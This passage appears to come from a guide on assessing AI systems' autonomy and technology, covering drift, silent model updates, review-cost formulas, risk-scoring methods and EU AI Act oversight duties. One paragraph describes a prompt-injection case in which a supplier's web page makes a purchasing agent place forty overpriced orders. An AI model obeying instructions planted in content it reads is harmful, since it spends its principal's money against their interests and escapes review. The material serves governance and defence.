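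Many customers may also be running copies of the same model, which share its errors. If the ranking model underrates carbon monoxide alarms, it does so for every agency that uses it on the same day. Each manager may see a single odd case that looks like bad luck, and only someone who can compare agencies will see the pattern. Checking the ranking with a second copy doesn't help, since it will probably make the same error. Each manager can stop only their own agency's copy, so the assessor needs to know who can stop all of them.

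Copies of a model that learn separately soon become different from one another. A factory with twenty learning machines may have twenty different models by the end of the year, so a test of one doesn't cover the rest.

### Continued learning and model drift

A model can get worse without changing at all, because the world around it changes. This is *model drift*. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry writing, distinguishes three forms, all of which could affect the repair agent:

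- *Data drift*: the inputs change. The agency takes on student flats, and messages start to arrive as slang and blurry photos.
- *Concept drift*: the right answer to the same input changes. The agency promises landlords that it will fix every leak within a day, so a dripping tap that was routine last month is now urgent.
- *Label drift*: the mix of outputs changes. In a cold snap, the share of repairs ranked as urgent rises from 5% to 20%.

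With *continued learning*, the model itself changes. (The EU's Machinery Regulation has its own term, self-evolving behaviour.) The OECD distinguishes passive learning, from a stream of data such as stock prices that the system can't affect, from active learning, in which the system's own actions help to produce the data. A robot arm that practises picking up a cup is an example of active learning. The repair agent's ranking model would be another if it learned from the manager's changes:

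1. On 1 March, the agency runs 200 old messages through the model. It ranks 190 correctly, and the agency approves it.
2. During a busy fortnight, the manager moves complaints about damp down the list because no builder is free.
3. The model adjusts its settings to match the manager's changes.
4. By April, it ranks new complaints about damp near the bottom. The manager assumes that they are minor and leaves them there, which reinforces the new ranking.
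5. The agency still has the March test result on file, but that version of the model is gone.

The approval was sound in March, and nobody broke a rule afterwards. Rerunning the 200 messages in April would probably reveal the change in the model, provided that enough of them mention damp. It wouldn't reveal data drift, because the old messages contain no student slang. To detect that, the agency also needs to test a fresh sample of messages.

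A person who reviews only failures can miss this kind of change. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes four versions of a robot that inspects solar farms. The third version can update its models after each mission, and an operator reviews the sensor data every time to check whether the models need updating. The fourth also updates its models after each mission, but the operator downloads the data only when a mission has failed. If a model gradually learned to overlook one kind of crack, the missions would still appear to succeed, so nobody would review the data.

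A fixed model's performance can also drift while its overall score stays high. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test of a malware detector trained on the first three months of a 14-month collection of files. Its alarm threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files by mistake, but in two of the later months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. Yet its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks malicious files above harmless ones, never fell below 0.9986 out of 1. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the detector caught 70–96% of it, compared with 97–99% of malware from familiar families. Monthly retraining kept the false alarm rate below 0.2% in every month but one. On another collection, the share of malware caught hardly changed over four months, so drift doesn't always appear quickly.

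Degradation isn't inevitable either. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of medical AI tools that will degrade. The figure is a good reason to check for drift, but it doesn't show how soon a particular system will need attention.

Checking a model's performance is difficult when the right answers arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a loan default, which happens months after the lending decision. In the meantime, engineers watch for changes in the inputs, but these are only weakly related to losses in performance.

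Automation can make the right answers even scarcer. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals lose the usual discrepancy audits once radiologists stop reporting on these X-rays. It suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. Without a check like this, taking the person out of the loop also removes the comparison that would have revealed drift.

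### A new model under the old name

Sometimes the supplier changes the model without the buyer knowing. Many products send each request to a language model on another company's servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that such a model can undergo, including further training, compression and new standing instructions, none of which requires a new name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes by monitoring 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested one token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something about the model has changed. The study identified 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can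 download and users might therefore expect to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the suspected changes may have made no practical difference, but buyers can't tell without testing.

An approval should name the exact version of everything that affects the system's output, not just the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that new prompts or reference documents can change a regulated product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the model version for each clinical release, recording the data and software behind it, and reassessing the performance claim after retraining, a new threshold or a change in how inputs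 are processed.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that the organisation using a hosted model should run its own tests on each update and automatically block any that fail. This is sensible, but it works only if the supplier announces updates and keeps the old version running during testing.

### The OECD's criteria and INSYTE

Two published frameworks cover much of this list. A two-page summary by the OECD (2022) puts its criteria for AI models as eleven questions:

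- Is any information about the model available?
- Does it use rules, data or both?
- Is it open-source or proprietary, and who manages it?
- Does it generate new content, distinguish between categories, or both?
- Is there one model or several?
- How did it acquire its knowledge?
- Does it evolve in the field?
- Did training happen centrally or on many local devices?
- Is it the same for every customer, customisable, or tailored to one customer's data?
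- Is its use deterministic or probabilistic?
- Can users get the information they need to understand its outputs?

None of the eleven covers speed or reversibility. Elsewhere in the framework, the OECD asks whether users can challenge or correct an output. That is useful, but correcting an output may not undo an action the system has already taken.

INSYTE, a framework by Porter and colleagues, rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions. One of their examples is CLARA, a clinical assistant that phones patients, for example to check for complications after surgery. Version 1 follows a script and uses a learned model to sort the patient's replies. Version 2 is a language model working from a single prompt, and version 3 puts language models inside a structure of written rules. Version 4 has several agents that can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine.

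| Dimension | A high level means that the system | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | works without explicit instructions on how to reach its goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | copes with uncertainty and change | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Breadth of functionality | does many types of task | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Depth of functionality | does tasks with many complex steps | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
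| Environmental diversity | works among many kinds of people, things and systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Environmental dynamism | works where conditions change often, fast or greatly | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Independence from intervention | works without people stepping in | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from oversight | works without people monitoring it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first three versions have the same two ratings for independence. In all of them, a clinician chooses whom to call and follows up on flagged patients, and nobody steps in during the call. A scale of autonomy alone would not distinguish them, even though a clinician can read version 1's whole script before the first call and version 2 has no script. Porter and colleagues say that even experts are unlikely to be able to check a system with high depth in real time, which makes live supervision a weak safeguard for versions 2 and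 4.

Some of the ratings are debatable. Version 3 has more written rules than version 2 but gets a higher rating for underspecification, which looks the wrong way round. Version 4 gets the top rating for independence from intervention even though a clinician signs off the tests and prescriptions, as regulation requires. On the OECD's scale, those actions have a human in the loop. Porter and colleagues print their reasons beside each rating, which makes such problems easy to find, and an assessor should do the same.

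The record also needs a separate line for whether a model keeps learning, because the adaptiveness level doesn't show this. Version 2 of CLARA is at level 4 because it can handle small talk and steer the patient back to their symptoms. The second version of the solar farm robot is also at level 4, and it can update its models after each mission.

Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE on systems such as robotaxis and medical triage tools. All nine people in the second round found the process usable, compared with four of the seven in the first, although Porter and colleagues counted "some effort" as usable. The trial measured how easy people found the framework, but not whether two people would give the same system the same ratings, which Aiken's survey did measure for levels of autonomy.

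INSYTE is most useful for comparing versions of a system and for getting engineers and users to discuss the same facts. It has no dimension for reversibility or for the number of copies, so it can't replace the full list.

### What to ask a supplier, and what to do with a blank

A buyer often can't find out how a system works, because the supplier keeps the details secret or doesn't know them either. The OECD allows for this by marking five of its eleven questions, including those about linked models and probabilistic output, for use where objective and consistent information is available. According to Porter and colleagues, an INSYTE rating shouldn't require anyone to disclose proprietary information. The assessor does need to know the type of model, the class of algorithms and what the system is meant to do. A supplier that won't reveal its training data can still say whether the model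 learns after release.

Which company to ask depends on who shaped the model. According to the OECD, the developer is generally best placed to manage most of the risks when every customer uses the same model, and it also bears most of the responsibility for a model tailored to one customer. When a customer retrains or customises a model, much of the responsibility shifts to that customer. If the repair agent's supplier built it on another company's language model, some questions have to go to that company.

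| Characteristic | What to ask for | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or learned model | The rules, or a description of the training data | Assume a learned model |
| Continued learning | What changes after release, from which data, and how to switch it off | Assume that it learns, and rerun a fixed set of cases regularly |
| Deterministic or probabilistic output | Whether the same input always gives the same output | Assume that it varies, and repeat the important tests |
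| Explainability | The facts behind ten past outputs | Assume that people see only the answer |
| Uncertainty | Confidence figures set against actual results | Don't rely on the figures |
| Actions and tools | Every tool, account and permission | Assume that it can do whatever its accounts allow |
| Speed | Time from decision to effect, and the most actions possible per minute | Measure both in a trial |
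| Reversibility | The steps, time limit and cost of undoing each action | Assume that nobody can undo it until a trial shows otherwise |
| Linked models | A diagram with the maker and version of each model | Assume several, and test the whole system after any update |
| Copies | How many customers use this version, and who can stop them all | Assume that every copy has the same error |

A blank should be recorded as "unknown". A blank beside "continued learning" doesn't necessarily mean no, even if the supplier's brochure doesn't mention learning, because the supplier may have skipped the question. "Not applicable" is a separate entry that needs a reason.

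Assuming the worst on every line would make most hosted products look the same, so the assessor should first use a trial to fill what gaps it can. Without the supplier's help, the letting agency can repeat a message 150 times, time the bookings and try to cancel one. It can't see the training data or count the other customers. It can only partly test for continued learning, because rerunning a fixed set of cases can reveal a change but can't rule one out. If the output is probabilistic, the agency also has to run each case several times, or it may mistake ordinary variation for a new model.

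Each entry should include its source and date. For example, "Does not learn after release (supplier's email, 4 May)" rests on weaker evidence than an entry backed by a contract that forbids changes without notice. An entry based on the agency's own test holds only for the version tested.

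## Assessing autonomy and technology together

The letting agency now has a level for each of its repair agent's functions and a record of how the agent works, but it can't tell from these how much checking to pay for. To work that out, an assessor can estimate what the agent's errors would cost under each arrangement on offer, then add the cost of the checking.

### A formula for errors and review

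The expected cost per period is:

N × p × (1 − d) × L + the cost of review

N is the number of actions, p is the chance that an action contains a harmful error, d is the share of those errors that a person or system catches in time, and L is the average loss from an error that is not caught in time. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) uses a similar sum of loss and oversight cost to choose the stages at which a person should inspect a long piece of work.

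The level of automation mainly determines d and the review cost. If a person must approve every action, that person has a chance to catch each error, and the company pays for their time. If no one reviews the actions, there is no review cost, but only automatic checks can stop an error. The technology affects d as well as the other terms.

| Term | Technical characteristics that change it |
|---|---|
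| N | Speed, number of copies |
| p | Rules or learned model, linked models, continued learning and drift |
| d | Speed, explainability, signals of uncertainty |
| L | Tools the system can use, reversibility |
| Review cost | Explainability, since a reviewer who sees the reasons needs less time |

The figures in this example are invented. An online shop's system pays 10,000 refunds a month. It makes a harmful error in 0.2% of them, or 20 a month, and each error costs €500. Reviewing a refund takes two minutes of work by someone paid €30 an hour, so each review costs €1.

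- With no review, the 20 errors cost €10,000.
- Reviewing every refund costs €10,000 and catches 70% of the errors. The other six cost €3,000, so the total is €13,000.
- If the system flags a tenth of the refunds as doubtful and a person reviews only those, the review costs €1,000 and catches 60% of the errors. The other eight cost €4,000, so the total is €5,000.

Reviewing everything is the worst of these options because the shop spends €10,000 to avoid €7,000 of losses. Flagged review costs less only because the flags pick out most of the errors. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, the flagged tenth must contain about 86% of all errors. Reviewing a random tenth would catch 7% of all errors and cost €10,300 in total.

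Suppose the shop replaces this system with an open-ended agent that can also send emails and issue vouchers. It makes errors just as often, and 19 in 20 still cost €500. The other one costs €50,000, perhaps because the agent sends a voucher to the whole mailing list. That raises the average loss per error to €2,975. The agent is also worse at flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong, so reviewing the flagged tenth catches only 30% of the errors.

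| Monthly cost (illustrative) | Original system | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| No review | €10,000 | €59,500 |
| Review of every refund | €13,000 | €27,850 |
| Review of a flagged tenth | €5,000 | €42,650 |

The shop can choose from the same levels in both columns, but full review is the worst choice for the original system and the best for the agent. Full review saves money compared with no review when p × d × L is more than the price of one review. That product is €0.70 for the original system and about €4.17 for the agent.

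The result depends on how many of the agent's errors the flags catch. If they caught 55%, flagged review would be the cheapest option again. Real systems with similar error rates can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

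The shop could also restrict the agent. If a control in the shop's own software capped the loss from any error at €500, flagged review would cost €8,000 even with the poor flags, less than a third of the cost of full review without the control. (A limit on single payments wouldn't be enough, since the agent might send out 5,000 vouchers worth €10 each.) A restriction like this is worth looking for before hiring reviewers.

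The formula also leaves out the reviewers' workload. Checking 10,000 refunds a month at two minutes each takes 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that review gets worse when requests are too frequent or rushed, so d won't stay at 70% if the volume doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same.

### What the average hides

The agent makes its €50,000 error once a month on average, but in about 37% of months it won't make one. A manager who runs the agent without review in such a month will see losses of around €9,500 and may conclude that review is a waste of money. In about 26% of months the agent will make two or more of these errors, and the average doesn't show whether the shop could survive that.

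The bad months are worse when errors have a common cause. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. One supplier's web page contains text telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. Darapaneni et al. note that a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order, but the agent follows the instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

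The formula gives the same expected loss whether forty errors are unrelated or have one cause, provided that p, d and L are the same. But when the errors have one cause, a reviewer tends to catch all of them or none. A reviewer who questions the first order can stop the other thirty-nine, while one who finds it plausible will probably find them all plausible. The same applies to many copies of one model. An assessor should therefore treat a shared error as a single event, and estimate the total loss by multiplying the number of copies, the number of actions each would take before anybody noticed, and the loss per action.

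L also depends on whose losses the assessor counts. If the system wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps the money and the customer loses it. That error looks like a gain in the shop's accounts, so a calculation based on them would favour a system that refuses too many refunds. Darapaneni and colleagues point out more generally that an agent's actions can harm people who had no part in the decision to use it, which weakens the owner's incentive to prevent the harm.

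Some losses should not be weighed against savings at all. A wrong refund can be corrected, and next month's savings can cover the cost. But if the letting agency's repair agent ranks a carbon monoxide alarm as routine and a tenant dies, no number of well-handled dripping taps makes up for the death. Pricing such harm isn't always wrong. Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, for instance when they decide which roads to improve, because they have to weigh one road against another for the same public. A letting agency that priced its tenants' lives would instead be weighing their safety against its own wage bill.

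### When a hard limit should replace the sum

When scores are added together, many small advantages can outweigh one grave defect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, for any weighted average with all weights above zero, one system can have a higher average than another but be worse on the dimension that matters most. For example, if five headings are weighted equally, a system that scores 10 on four of them and 0 on safety averages 8, and ranks above a system that scores 7 on all five. The paper concludes that a score may be used to rank systems that already meet the essential requirements, but shouldn't be used to decide whether they meet them.

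The same order works for the cost formula. The assessor first rules out every arrangement that breaks a hard limit, however good its flags or low its review costs, then picks the cheapest of those that remain. For the repair agent, a limit might be that a message mentioning gas, smoke or an alarm never waits in the ordinary queue, however the model ranks it.

A hard limit is appropriate when an error could kill or injure somebody or take away their rights, when a serious loss would be permanent, or when a single event could ruin the organisation. It is also appropriate when nobody has a sound basis for estimating the worst case, because the formula would turn a guess into a precise-looking total. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly allows automated policy to handle low-risk, reversible actions but keeps human review for those that are irreversible, high-impact, novel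 or low-confidence.

Limits also cost money. If the shop required approval for every refund because a few might be wrong, it would spend €8,000 a month more than it does with flagged review, and the extra approvals would prevent only financial losses. Whoever sets a limit should record the harm it prevents, so that someone can later tell whether it still applies.

### Four methods from 2026

Four methods published in 2026 assess autonomy together with other properties of a system. They produce different kinds of answer when applied to the open-ended refund agent.

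Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil distinguish an agent's capability from its permitted level of autonomy, which their method determines. The assessor first rates capability on a scale from C1 to C5. An agent that can plan and complete an open-ended workflow is at C4, so it may have at most A4 autonomy, at which people set goals and constraints but don't supervise each step. The assessor then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, the agent gets a lower level, such as A3, where a person supervises and each action needs approval, a way to undo it, or some other safeguard. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

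The method puts the decisions in a sensible order. It also has the assessor rate the whole system instead of its parts, because their levels can differ. ExxonMobil's data-repair system reaches C4, although each of its sub-agents is only at C3. But the method leaves the most important question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk questionnaire. ExxonMobil has applied the method to its two systems, which shows that it is usable, but Zheng and colleagues report no figures on errors or losses under the levels they chose, or on whether different assessors agree.

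Permission can also be a poor guide to how much harm is possible. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, bases risk on the actions an agent could plausibly reach through its tools, credentials and connections if a control failed. If the refund agent is permitted to issue vouchers of up to €50 but its login works for any amount, VITAL would base the agent's risk on what the login allows. An assessor can combine the two approaches by using permission to assign the level and reach to estimate L.

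Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate autonomy from *agency*, by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect. Autonomy has the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer. Agency has five levels of its own:

1. The model works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a checker for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
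4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

The refund agent is at level 5 for agency regardless of who approves its payments. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility is a property of the action, not of the person who authorises it. A manager's approval may make a mistaken payment less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover.

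They also argue that the two scales constrain each other. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the system's agency should shrink to what the model can handle reliably without them. A designer can therefore reduce autonomy by adding fixed checkpoints and escalating doubtful cases to a person, or reduce agency by removing tools, restricting what a tool accepts, or holding changes as drafts until somebody commits them. In the formula, restricting a tool lowers L, while a draft stage raises d by giving people more time. A stronger model lowers p, which Safin and Balta say can justify autonomy that would have been unsafe with a weaker one.

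Safin and Balta illustrate the method with two public-sector examples. In one, an agency's system sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. A person originally had to approve each email, but the designers removed this checkpoint as the classifier improved, and now only low-confidence items go to a person. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible because a human recipient can correct a mistake. That rating seems generous, since a recipient who forwards a misdirected document may already have read it. They give no error rates for either example. Their diagram of which combinations are viable is a sketch not based on a formula, and they leave testing it to future work.

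The third method sorts systems into risk tiers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, reversibility and data sensitivity. An agent is placed in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or has the top level of autonomy. This is meant to stop low scores from cancelling out a dangerous one. In the paper's example, a decision-support system that handles regulated data averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because it scores 3 on data sensitivity.

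ARC also calculates the average score, but it never affects the tier. An agent is low-risk if all its scores are 1, medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and high-risk if any score is 3. The average can reach the 1.5 threshold only if at least one score is 2 or higher, which already makes the agent at least medium-risk.

The maximum rule is useful for flagging high-risk systems but too coarse to compare systems well. Full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 under ARC's definitions, so the shop's original refund system and the open-ended agent are both high-risk, even though their expected losses differ sixfold. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are high-risk and none is low-risk, and even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is medium-risk.

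The scores are illustrations based on typical systems, not assessments of real ones, and at least one looks wrong. Liu and colleagues give agents that make purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, the score for systems that only read or advise. Under their own rubric, many of these agents would get a 3, which would move them from the medium to the high tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently but report no test of how often they do.

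Darapaneni and colleagues treat autonomy as a quantity to optimise. They write the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of one review and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. β measures how far errors spread through later actions that also go unreviewed. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, each extra unreviewed action adds more harm than the one before. For h smaller than c, the cost is then lowest at

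a = (c − h) / (2βh)

or at full autonomy if that comes to more than 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at 80% of the review cost, the best share of unreviewed actions is about 8%. For an agent whose harm is a third of the review cost, Darapaneni and colleagues give 78%, but their formula gives 67%. (The 78% fits a ratio of 0.3.)

This model includes the spread of errors, which the simpler formula leaves out, but it assumes that a reviewer catches every error and that all actions are equally worth reviewing. For the original refund system, h and c are both €1, so if errors don't spread, the cost is €10,000 a month whatever share of refunds is reviewed. The model can't represent the €5,000 option, because that depends on choosing which refunds to review. Darapaneni and colleagues partly allow for differences between actions by setting autonomy separately for each class. Some classes get no autonomy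 whatever the cost, and the number of reviewers limits how much review is possible.

They also suggest spending no more on controls than about 37% of the expected loss, based on a result from information security research. This rule is safer as a prompt to check the sums than as a limit, because it assumes that each extra euro buys much less protection than the last. If the shop had no flags and a review cost 60 cents, reviewing every refund would cost €6,000 and reduce losses from €10,000 to €3,000. The shop would save €1,000 a month, even though it spent 60% of the expected loss on reviews.

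Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the parameters of their model, and they suggest measuring harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes another way to grade agents, describes a fuller test of such methods. Independent raters would grade the same agents to see whether their grades match. Other people, who hadn't seen the grades, would then record how the agents handled faults and attacks and, where data existed, how many incidents they caused. This study is still only a plan. Until someone runs one like it, the four methods are better supported as ways to organise an assessment than as predictors of harm.

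### Adding and multiplying scores

Many organisations combine ratings instead of estimating losses in money. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, introduces a method that multiplies ratings for criticality, autonomy, permissions and impact. In its examples, scores range from 1 for a content helper to 48 for an agent that can change access policies in a live system.

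Such ratings are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the differences between them. A 4 for autonomy is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much, so halving the rating halves the score even if it doesn't halve the risk. Suppose the shop rates average losses of up to €1,000 as 2 and those of up to €10,000 as 3, and rates the chance of error as 2 for both of its systems. Replacing the original system with the agent raises the score from 4 to 6, while the expected loss rises from €10,000 to €59,500. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that, with realistic classes from IT security, two risks can have the same score even when one is almost a thousand times larger than the other.

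Adding, however, can overstate the risk of a system with many harmless tools. *Recursive Governance* (2026) shows this with a score that multiplies impact by autonomy and then adds points for each tool. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 points, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. Ten read-only tools therefore add as much as one that can send money, and a search tool with dozens of data sources can end up in the top risk tier. The paper replaces this score with one that limits how much the tools can add.

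The best-known criticism concerns risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine a rating for frequency with one for severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can also give the smaller risk the higher rating. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 count as "high", and a harm is low-risk with no high scores and medium-risk with one. A harm with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is then rated below one with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05, although its severity multiplied by its frequency is four times as large (0.14 compared with 0.035).

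Cox showed that when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, a risk matrix can do worse than guessing at random. AI agents often fit this pattern. The refund agent, for example, makes many €500 errors and an occasional €50,000 one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods.

The best reply comes from Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), who tested a risk matrix on real data in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* They used Canadian figures for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), the case that worried Cox. The "low" band contained risks that differed a thousandfold, but every infection in the medium band carried a greater risk than any in the low band.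 Vatanpour and colleagues could produce a wrong order only by adding invented data points that fitted the trend. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was mild. None of the twelve infections was rated high risk, so the matrix only had to separate low from medium. Vatanpour and colleagues also used scales on which each step was about ten times the previous one, so a step on either axis changed the risk by a similar factor. Many scales for AI systems, including ARC's, don't work like that. A matrix seems adequate for deciding what to look at first, but less so for deciding how much review to do.

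An organisation can also keep the ratings separate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) records an autonomy tier alongside six separate entries, including reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the number of parties affected. A committee that insists on a single number can at least ask for a measure of spread too. *AURA* (2025), a scoring method for agents, reports whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in one or two places, so a dangerous entry is noticeable even when the average is low.

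Rough estimates are often enough to use the real quantities Krisper prefers, even when nobody knows the exact values. If the shop audited 1,000 of its original system's refunds, it would expect to find about two errors, and finding two would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. With the other figures unchanged, flagged review is the cheapest option for any rate between about 0.03% and 1.8%, so the shop can choose it with some confidence without knowing p precisely.

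The agent is harder to assess this way because an audit of 1,000 of its actions would have less than a one in ten chance of including a €50,000 error. The shop could easily take L to be €500 and choose the wrong arrangement. A control that makes the large error impossible works even if nobody has estimated that error correctly.

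## What the law requires at different levels

The cheapest arrangement that stays within an organisation's own limits may still be illegal, so the assessor also has to check the law. Legislators rarely use a scale of levels like the OECD's. Some of their rules depend on how much a system does without people, others on how it learns, and a few on both.

| Rule | Autonomy matters | Technology matters | What else matters |
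|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: which systems are high-risk | Hardly | No | What the system is for, and what happens if it fails |
| EU AI Act: human oversight | Yes | No | Risk and context of use |
| EU AI Act: feedback loops | No | Yes, continued learning | |
| EU Machinery Regulation: assessment by an outside body | No | Yes, self-evolving behaviour | Whether it ensures safety |
| EU Machinery Regulation: self-evolving control systems | Yes | Yes | |
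| EU Machinery Regulation: autonomous mobile machines | Yes | No | |
| Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Yes | Yes, machine learning | How critical the function is |
| EU data protection law (GDPR): automated decisions | Yes | No | Effect on the person |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): change control plans | No | Yes, planned model updates | |

### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act

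The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a general law for AI in every sector. Its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), closely follows the OECD's. The system must operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Mücke and Hubert (2025) illustrate the difference between autonomy and adaptiveness with YOLO, an object-recognition network that developers train once, offline. It recognises objects by itself but doesn't adapt. Launer and Karrasch (2026) point out in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that a system doesn't have to be adaptive to fall under the Act, so the Act can still apply to YOLO.

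Autonomy therefore helps determine whether the Act applies, but most of the Act's duties fall only on *high-risk* systems, and a system's level of automation has little effect on whether it is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education or essential services. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one, if that product must be assessed by an outside body. A program that only recommends job applicants will usually be high-risk, even though a person makes every decision.

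A home heating controller usually won't count as a safety component, even with no human in the loop. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a thermostat that learns a household's routines is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. An AI system that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. The guidelines count drift, wrong outputs and delays as possible failures. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to their opening chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

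In July 2026 the EU wrote a similar test into the Act. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience, quality control and the like, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That condition doesn't mention property, although the Act's definition of a safety component does. It is therefore unclear whether a quality-control system is excluded if its failure could wreck a machine but hurt nobody.

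The level does matter for some systems listed in Annex III. A system that only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to document why the system isn't high-risk.

The letting agency's repair agent probably falls outside all eight areas. If the agency used similar software to judge whether applicants were creditworthy, that function would be high-risk. It may remain high-risk even if the work is split among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines also cover interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

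### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 contains the Act's main rule on autonomy. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers can build these measures into the system, specify them for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both.

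Suppose an employer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants and assigns a recruiter to oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the recruiter must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter might need to know that it has seen few applications from career changers.
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
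- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 80 is a percentage or a rank.
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- intervene or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires the recruiter to approve each ranking. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act generally requires a switch and leaves the gate optional, so a high-risk system may take individual actions with nobody involved. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

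A person may also reverse an output too late, for instance after the system has sent a rejection and the applicant has taken another job. Article 14 doesn't set a time by which the person must be able to act, so an assessor has to work that out from the recorded speed and reversibility.

The article also does not explain how oversight should change as autonomy rises. "Commensurate" oversight could mean that people approve more of the system's actions, or that they get better alarms because they could not keep up with the approvals, so for now two competent assessors could reasonably disagree. European standards bodies are writing a standard on human oversight that may narrow the meaning.

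Deployers also have duties, which *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025) lists for members of the VDMA, the German machine builders' association. Deployers must assign oversight to competent, trained staff, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell employees before using it at work.

Article 15 adds a duty that depends on the system's technology. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become input for later learning. The manager who kept moving complaints about damp down the list created this kind of feedback loop.

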